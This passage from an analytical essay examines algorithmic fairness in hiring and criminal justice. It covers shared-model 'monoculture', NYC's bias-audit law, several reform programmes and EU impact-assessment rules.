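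The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the top-rated quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had instead chosen applicants at random, independently of the others, 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews were no doubt plainly unsuitable, so the gap overstates the harm.

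Their next simulation supports Hedden and Raghavan. It had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each, so 30 people went without work however the firms chose. Those who found jobs were happier with them when all firms shared a model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which helps people who have little time to apply. A person who made 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as a person who made one when decisions were random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model.

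Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate shared prejudice from other kinds of agreement among models. They asked ten fairly small open models to choose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, then changed one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They ran each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

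| | Raw models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants shut out | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least affected demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most affected demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the increase came from the models' agreement on matters other than demographic traits, which rose about four times as much after post-training as their agreement in bias. Bone and colleagues think the models had become better at recognising relevant skills and qualifications. Measures of how well an applicant matched the job explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices after post-training, up from 9.3%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and nobody checked whether the chosen applicants would have done the job better.

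Age accounts for most of the difference between groups. After post-training, the models shut out 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, while they tended to favour women and Black applicants slightly. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes inequality worse. The gap between the most and least affected groups did grow in percentage points, from 5.4 to 9.5, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

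### New York City's audits

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, one of the first laws aimed directly at hiring algorithms. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner who enforces it, told the City Council that employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, and that they must publish information about the audit. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive.

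The city's guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor past data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official worked example appears to merge all these data before calculating ratios. An auditor who did this with the pymetrics data would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and miss all 82 positions. The auditor could avoid this by calculating the ratios for each position, which would require no new data.

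Systemic rejection would be harder to audit. The law's ratios compare groups, so they cannot show whether one person has been rejected by ten firms. An auditor would have to track applicants across employers, and if those employers used different vendors, no single vendor would hold all the records. Two products built on similar language models could also pass separate audits and still reject the same people.

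Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors found errors in the city's checks on employers' compliance and problems in how it handled complaints.

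## What a systemic alternative would require, 2021 to 2026

New York City has struggled to enforce even a narrow test of hiring software. Anyone who proposes a wider test has to explain who would apply it, what evidence they would need and who would have to make changes in response to the results. Four programmes published since 2021 answer these questions differently.

Green asks reformers to reduce both the inequality that feeds into a decision and the harm that follows from it. *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021) asks designers to favour groups that society has wronged. *Algorithmic Pluralism*, by Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and two co-authors, calls for people to have more routes to jobs, homes and education. Narayanan wants researchers to study the whole organisation that uses an algorithm, including its staff.

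| Programme | What it examines | Who must act | Evidence it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Inequality before a decision and harm after it | Legislatures, courts and agencies | Which reforms reduce either one | Officials deny that the inequality is unjust, or lack support for reform |
| *Algorithmic Reparation* | Past wrongs to the people an algorithm scores | Designers, with lawmakers' permission | Who suffered the wrongs and what would make up for them | Courts or voters reject it |
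| *Algorithmic Pluralism* | How many routes lead to an opportunity | Regulators and employers | Records of refusals across a whole sector | Routes multiply but places do not |
| Narayanan | An organisation's goals, policies and individual decisions | The organisation, and the public on redistribution | Studies of how staff use the software | The organisation cannot agree on its goals, or the public prefers things as they are |

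### Reforms before and after the decision

Green considers a risk tool that never makes a mistake. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 defendants, it would flag only the 500 people in group A and the 250 in group B who will reoffend. Precision and both error rates would be equal across the groups, but a court that detained everyone flagged would jail twice as many people from group A as from group B. If group A reoffends more because of past discrimination, the court would be adding punishment to the harm already done by that discrimination, which error rates do not measure.

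Green's alternative has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, they can use ordinary fairness metrics. Otherwise, they look for ways to reform what leads up to the decision or what follows from it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help with those reforms.

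For pretrial detention, the reforms before the decision would reduce crime risk in Black communities. Green cites studies finding that access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime. The reforms after the decision would weaken the link between a high score and jail. Courts could stop detaining people charged with misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, or offer practical support to people with high scores.

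Several places have restricted detention in this way without seeing reoffending rise, according to Green. On its own, this is weak evidence, because reoffending might have fallen without the restrictions. A stronger study that he cites, by Will Dobbie and colleagues (2018), used the random assignment of judges to cases. It found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but leads to more later, with no net effect on crime. Detention also made defendants more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work.

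Algorithms play a smaller part in this programme than in courts that rely on risk scores. Several US states use them to clear old criminal records faster, which probably helps poor and minority residents most. Analysts have also used statistics on police stops to support campaigns against stop-and-frisk.

### Whether the reforms escape the conflict between metrics

Green says such reforms offer an "escape" from the proof that fairness metrics conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. The table tests this claim on groups A and B, with an imperfect tool whose precision and true positive rate both stay at 60%. The earlier reform lowers group A's reoffending rate from 50% to 40%. The later one limits detention to people facing serious charges, assumed to be three in ten of those flagged.

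| People jailed who would not reoffend | Group A | Group B | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 750 (13.3%) | 3 |
| Less reoffending in group A | 160 of 600 (26.7%) | 100 of 750 (13.3%) | 2 |
| Detention for serious charges only | 60 of 500 (12%) | 30 of 750 (4%) | 3 |
| Both reforms | 48 of 600 (8%) | 30 of 750 (4%) | 2 |

Reducing the inequality weakens the conflict but ends it only when the groups reoffend at the same rate, which might take generations. Limiting detention does not affect the conflict, since group A's rate is still three times group B's. But it keeps 210 people who would not have reoffended out of jail, compared with 40 for reducing the inequality.

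It also releases 315 people who will reoffend. Green's case for it therefore depends heavily on the finding that detention does not reduce crime overall. If that finding is wrong, the court avoids the conflict between metrics but faces one between liberty and safety.

The table supports Green's weaker claim, that reform after the decision would lower the stakes of the dilemma, but "escape" is too strong a word for this result. The dilemma can return if a high score brings help with housing, although missing out on help is usually less serious than going to jail. The people with a complaint are then those the tool misses, and a city with too few places must again decide which group's errors matter more.

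Green admits that he offers no precise roadmap and that his questions have no neutral answers. People who favour the usual metrics tend to answer no to both of his opening questions, even about pretrial detention. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in the answers. To choose among reforms, he follows the sociologist Erik Olin Wright in asking whether a reform is desirable, then whether it would work, and finally whether it could win enough support.

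### Redress through the score

Davis, Williams and Yang, two sociologists and a computer scientist, go further than Green because they would change the score itself. They discuss the CV screening program that Amazon scrapped. Amazon had tried to keep gender out of the program, but it learned from ten years of mostly male hiring and marked down CVs with signs that the applicant was a woman, such as a degree from a women's college.

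Some critics would put gender back into hiring models and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. They would also consider lowering scores for stereotypical signs of white masculinity, and would adjust for race, age and disability. They think a company that could not achieve fairer representation this way should not use machine learning to hire. For courts, they suggest a higher risk threshold for Black defendants and correcting for heavy policing.

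Legal reparation usually requires an identifiable wrongdoer, a victim and a link between them. Davis, Williams and Yang drop this requirement because structural harm rarely has a clear cause. But the link also helps determine how much the wrongdoer owes. Without it, an engineer at Amazon would have to decide whether women should get five extra points or fifteen, and when to stop adding them. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, observes that philosophers dispute what "reparations" means.

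Using algorithms to redress past discrimination is easier to defend when the wrong is specific. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes proposals to use algorithms to estimate the cost of housing reparations and to design lending programmes that make up for discriminatory housing policies. A government can name those policies and find the neighbourhoods they harmed. If a legislature has already voted for redress, the algorithm only helps carry it out.

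US law is a serious obstacle to the hiring proposal. Davis, Williams and Yang acknowledge that many laws and company policies restrict the use of protected characteristics. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race or sex. Amazon could recruit at women's colleges, but it could not lawfully add points to women's test scores.

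The paper also predicts political resistance like the backlash against affirmative action. It responds that designers have no neutral option, because an algorithm that ignores existing inequality helps preserve it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks leaving gender out makes a program neutral, but it does not establish that an employer's engineers have the authority to decide how much redress society owes.

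These critics want the communities affected by algorithms to help design them, and archivists to help choose the data. Their best example of success is the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that audited facial analysis software by race and gender. Several companies then made their software more accurate for darker-skinned women, and the group joined a campaign against police use of facial recognition that led to several moratoria. The audit used an ordinary fairness metric, comparing error rates between groups, and contributed to a much wider campaign.

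Davis and Williams (2026) have since expanded the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*, which treats algorithms as "entry points and levers" for social change.

### More routes to an opportunity

Jain and colleagues take their main idea from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who uses the term "bottleneck" for a decision that controls access to many opportunities. They illustrate it with an imaginary society in which warriors have all the wealth and respect. Every sixteen-year-old enters a contest of strength, courage and strategy, and only the winners become warriors. Warriors' children usually win because they are better fed and trained.

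Even if the society trained every child equally from birth, a gifted musician with poor aim would still have no prospects, because the society has only one route to a good life. Jain and colleagues therefore want more kinds of valued work and more ways to qualify for it.

A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. Jain and colleagues would deal with severe bottlenecks first, even legitimate ones. This is reasonable for hiring software, but severity alone cannot determine what to do. A medical licensing exam, for example, is a severe bottleneck, but few patients would want doctors to practice without passing it.

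They also ask what has to be plural. Employers could use different models, criteria, procedures or decision-makers, but none of these helps if the same people are still rejected. They imagine one algorithm that gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. It leaves almost everyone with good chances, even though there is a single decision-maker and a single criterion. They conclude that variety in algorithms matters only as a means to variety in who gets opportunities.

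One way to get this variety is a lottery among applicants whom the software cannot reliably tell apart. For example, an employer with ten interviews to offer might find the applicants ranked 6th to 15th too close to separate. It could interview the top five and fill the other five places by drawing at random from those ten. An applicant ranked 12th by every employer would never get an interview under strict ranking. If three employers each held their own draw, that applicant would have a one in eight chance of getting no interview.

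The applicant ranked 8th would lose a guaranteed interview, and the employers would hire no more people than before. Hedden and Raghavan raise this objection to attacks on monoculture. More routes help most when they lead to additional places, or when second-best options are good enough that losing a contest matters less. The proposal is also less suited to punishment. A court could draw lots among defendants with similar scores, but few people would accept that as a reason to jail someone.

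Jain and colleagues want regulators to find severe bottlenecks, because one employer cannot see whom its competitors reject. They want the EEOC to collect data on rejections across a whole job sector. If the data showed that everyone who took time off to care for a child was being rejected everywhere, employers could let applicants explain the gap. Where direct competitors share an algorithm, the Federal Trade Commission could use competition law. Jain and colleagues cite lawsuits over RealPage, rent-setting software that landlords allegedly used to fix prices.

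In 2026, however, the EEOC proposed rescinding the selection guidelines and voted to end employers' annual workforce reports. A state regulator could still collect the data, but only for its part of a national labour market.

### A bandage for a bandage

Narayanan thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is usually a category error, because fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision. He suspects that many employers have no good way to identify who will do a job well, and that automated screening lets them avoid admitting it. He calls an audit that certifies the screening software as unbiased "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself only covers up the employers' problem.

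Screening games and one-way video interviews are most common in low-paid work such as retail and call centres. Psychologists and software engineers, who build these tools, seldom face them when applying for jobs. Narayanan thinks that performing for a machine demeans applicants, and that this burden falls mainly on people with low incomes. A fairness metric for one employer's software would not show this pattern because it compares only that employer's applicants.

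Critics often add that small improvements delay deeper reform. Narayanan says this is hard to test, and he is not sure whether the push for fairness has made injustice worse or just failed to reduce it much.

He groups the harms that persist under three root causes:

- The institution itself is broken, and the unequal numbers are a symptom. Prisons and welfare offices need reform movements of their own.
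- People cannot get an explanation or appeal. Agencies resist giving them one because it takes staff, and saving staff was often the reason for automating.
- People disagree about how much inequality a company or agency should correct.

These causes need different remedies, and an appeal is usually the easiest to specify. A legislature can require a welfare office to explain each accusation of fraud and to stop collecting the debt until someone has heard the appeal. This rule would have helped Dutch parents whether or not the tax office's model flagged foreign families more often.

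### Goals and policies in an algorithmic bureaucracy

Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which people and software share the work of making decisions. He divides this work into setting goals, writing policies and judging individual cases.

Setting goals is difficult because officials often do not know exactly what they want. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by comparing actual policies. An official may be unable to say how much speed is worth relative to accuracy, yet easily choose between two ways of processing claims. Software needs that trade-off specified in advance, and if officials cannot specify it, programmers may choose whatever is easiest to measure.

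Narayanan uses organ transplants as an example. Doctors may want to save the most years of life, but they may also think some patients have a stronger claim. Algorithms have given more weight to the first aim, and he says this change in medical ethics happened without much public debate. He wants organisations to state their goals in terms the public can understand, and to revise those goals after seeing the policies that result.

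On policy, he objects that researchers measure accuracy carefully but leave other important choices, such as the cut-off for detention, to intuition. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson (2022) asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely dangerous defendant should be detained, and that no existing risk tool can identify such people. A survey cannot settle what liberty is worth, but this one addresses a choice that comparisons between algorithms usually leave out.

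Agencies can also ask whether better prediction is worth its price. Suppose a city has €1 million for a support programme that costs €1,000 a person, and a prediction model would cost €200,000. With the model, the city can help 800 people. If half of them are among the neediest, it reaches 400 of that group. Without the model, it can help 1,000 people. If it chooses them by a simple rule and 45% are among the neediest, it reaches 450. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that wider access can be the better investment under certain conditions.

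### Kentucky judges and one risk tool

The caseworkers and judges who apply a policy to individual cases are what political scientists call street-level bureaucrats. Narayanan quotes Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where introducing a risk assessment helped white defendants more than Black ones. The tool was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion, but judges in mostly white rural counties responded to it by setting easier bail terms, while judges in more racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

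For example, this can happen if judges in each place treat the races alike but more white defendants live where the judges became more lenient.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 | 10 points |
| City | 500 | 500 | 2 points |
| Average rise across both places | 7.1 points | 3.3 points | |

An audit of the tool or of either court would find nothing wrong, because the disparity appears only when someone compares courts across the state. Albright's study, which also used data from Kentucky, found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. The two findings call for different remedies. The state has to review individual decisions if judges treat similar defendants differently by race, but it could set common rules for bail if whole counties respond differently.

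Removing judges' discretion would prevent both problems but create others. Judges who override a score often have a moral reason that the score does not account for, such as the lower culpability of a young defendant. In another study that Narayanan cites, 10% of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. Most judges did not, so a court would have to find out what the successful ones were doing.

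### Redistribution and democratic politics

In 2016 Amazon used data on costs and efficiency to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. Journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live where the service was available. Narayanan thinks this approach was unjust because it perpetuated racial inequality. But he sees no technical answer to the questions of how much of a country's past injustice Amazon should remedy and who should decide.

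He argues that this question belongs to democratic politics, meaning public debate as well as elections. Researchers who choose a fairness metric can end up deciding how much to redistribute while appearing only to enforce a technical standard, and opponents will resist once they notice. He thinks scholars who want more redistribution should try to change public opinion, although many in the field think this takes too long for people who have already waited for generations.

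Their impatience has some basis, because majorities created many of these inequalities and the workers at Duke Power won their case in court, not in an election. But the court was applying a law that Congress had passed after years of public campaigning. The history of disparate impact since 2025 also supports Narayanan, because the next government easily abandoned a remedy that lacked lasting political support.

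### The EU's impact assessments

Two European laws come closer than any fairness metric to requiring a systemic assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. As adopted in 2024, it applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe:

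- the process in which the organisation will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people it is likely to affect and the specific harms they may suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The organisation must then report the results to a national authority. A welfare office would have to consider complaints and consequences before it flagged anyone, and the Dutch tax office failed badly on both. But the duty has large gaps. Most private employers would not have to write an assessment, even though the Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because it followed a simple rule written by people. Each organisation also assesses only its own use. Ten banks could rely on the same credit score and submit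 ten assessments, and Article 27 does not require anyone to compare them.

No organisation has to comply with the duty yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July. It postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date in its summary, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the fields affected.

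Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Organisations therefore now have more freedom to run narrow tests that compare groups, but they have over a year before they must assess how their decisions affect people.

### The Digital Services Act's risk reports

The Digital Services Act already applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. They must consider how their recommendation, moderation and advertising systems contribute to these risks, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. Google would have to consider search results like those Safiya Noble found for the query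 "black girls".

The companies published their first reports in late 2024. Civil society groups that reviewed them complained that the reports were mostly about harmful posts by users and said too little about the platforms' own design. The groups also found too little data in the reports to check the companies' claims that their safeguards worked. A company can remove a bad post at little cost, whereas changing what its algorithm recommends may reduce its income.

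Balch (2024) argues in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* that reforming algorithms fails because large technology firms control the money, hardware and expertise behind them, and also shape the standards for responsible development. A firm that writes its own risk report has a similar advantage, since it decides which harms to investigate and holds most of the evidence. Regulators can limit the firm's control by demanding data and imposing fines, but they first have to know what is missing.

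The Digital Services Act requires regulators to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks across platforms, which gives a wider view than any single company's report can. The law does not cover bail, loans or most hiring, so the overview would not help there.

### Whether a wide remit lets everyone off

A narrow metric has a great practical advantage because a specific organisation can fail it. Under the four-fifths rule, a rejected applicant can cite an employer's selection rates, and the employer has to respond. As an inquiry widens to include schools, housing and history, each organisation can more easily blame another.

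Mike Ananny, a communications scholar, served on a university task force that examined software for supervising online exams. Johnson (2023) retells the case in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*. The task force confirmed that the software made more errors with darker-skinned students. Ananny found that the fault could lie in several places: the vendor had built a flawed system that assumed every student had a quiet room, lecturers might accept its flags without question, and the university had come to rely on large classes with very little staff time.

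All of these explanations may be true, which gives each party a reason to wait for the others. The vendor can say that housing is not its responsibility, and lecturers can say that they did not choose the class size. A simple order to equalise the error rates would at least require one company to act by a set date.

Narrow complaints have also produced results. Besides the changes at Amazon and in a British police force, Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with a Facebook system meant to reduce disparities in who sees its adverts. He says companies and governments have generally been willing to fix the problem when it really was a discriminatory algorithm. Green's programme, by contrast, has no point at which a court could rule that a county had failed to reduce inequality enough.

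Ananny replies that whoever defines an error also decides who has to fix it. If the university treats the exam software's mistakes as a technical fault, the vendor can correct them privately and students will still have no say, whereas treating them as a public problem lets people demand changes from the university as well. Narrow accountability can also hold companies to the wrong standard. For example, a hiring vendor can pass its bias audit every year without ever showing that its scores predict good work.

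A wide inquiry can still lead to specific duties. The task force could ask the vendor to publish error rates by skin tone, require lecturers to hear a student's side before imposing a penalty, and have the university provide quiet rooms. Anyone could check whether each party had met its duty. Young's theory allows for this, since it keeps liability alongside shared responsibility.

Some broad measures can also be quantified. A regulator with records from many employers could publish the share of applicants whom every employer rejected, as Bommasani and colleagues did for one vendor. A state could report how much each county's release rate changed after its judges received risk scores. Investigators could use these figures to decide where to look, though the figures would not show who was at fault.

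This answers the objection for appeals, limits on detention and sector-wide audits, because in each case a court or regulator could order a particular organisation to act. The objection remains unanswered for Green's pre-decision reforms, because no defendant can sue over the schools and housing that made group A's reoffending rate higher. The officials who could improve those conditions are accountable mainly to voters, many of whom live elsewhere.
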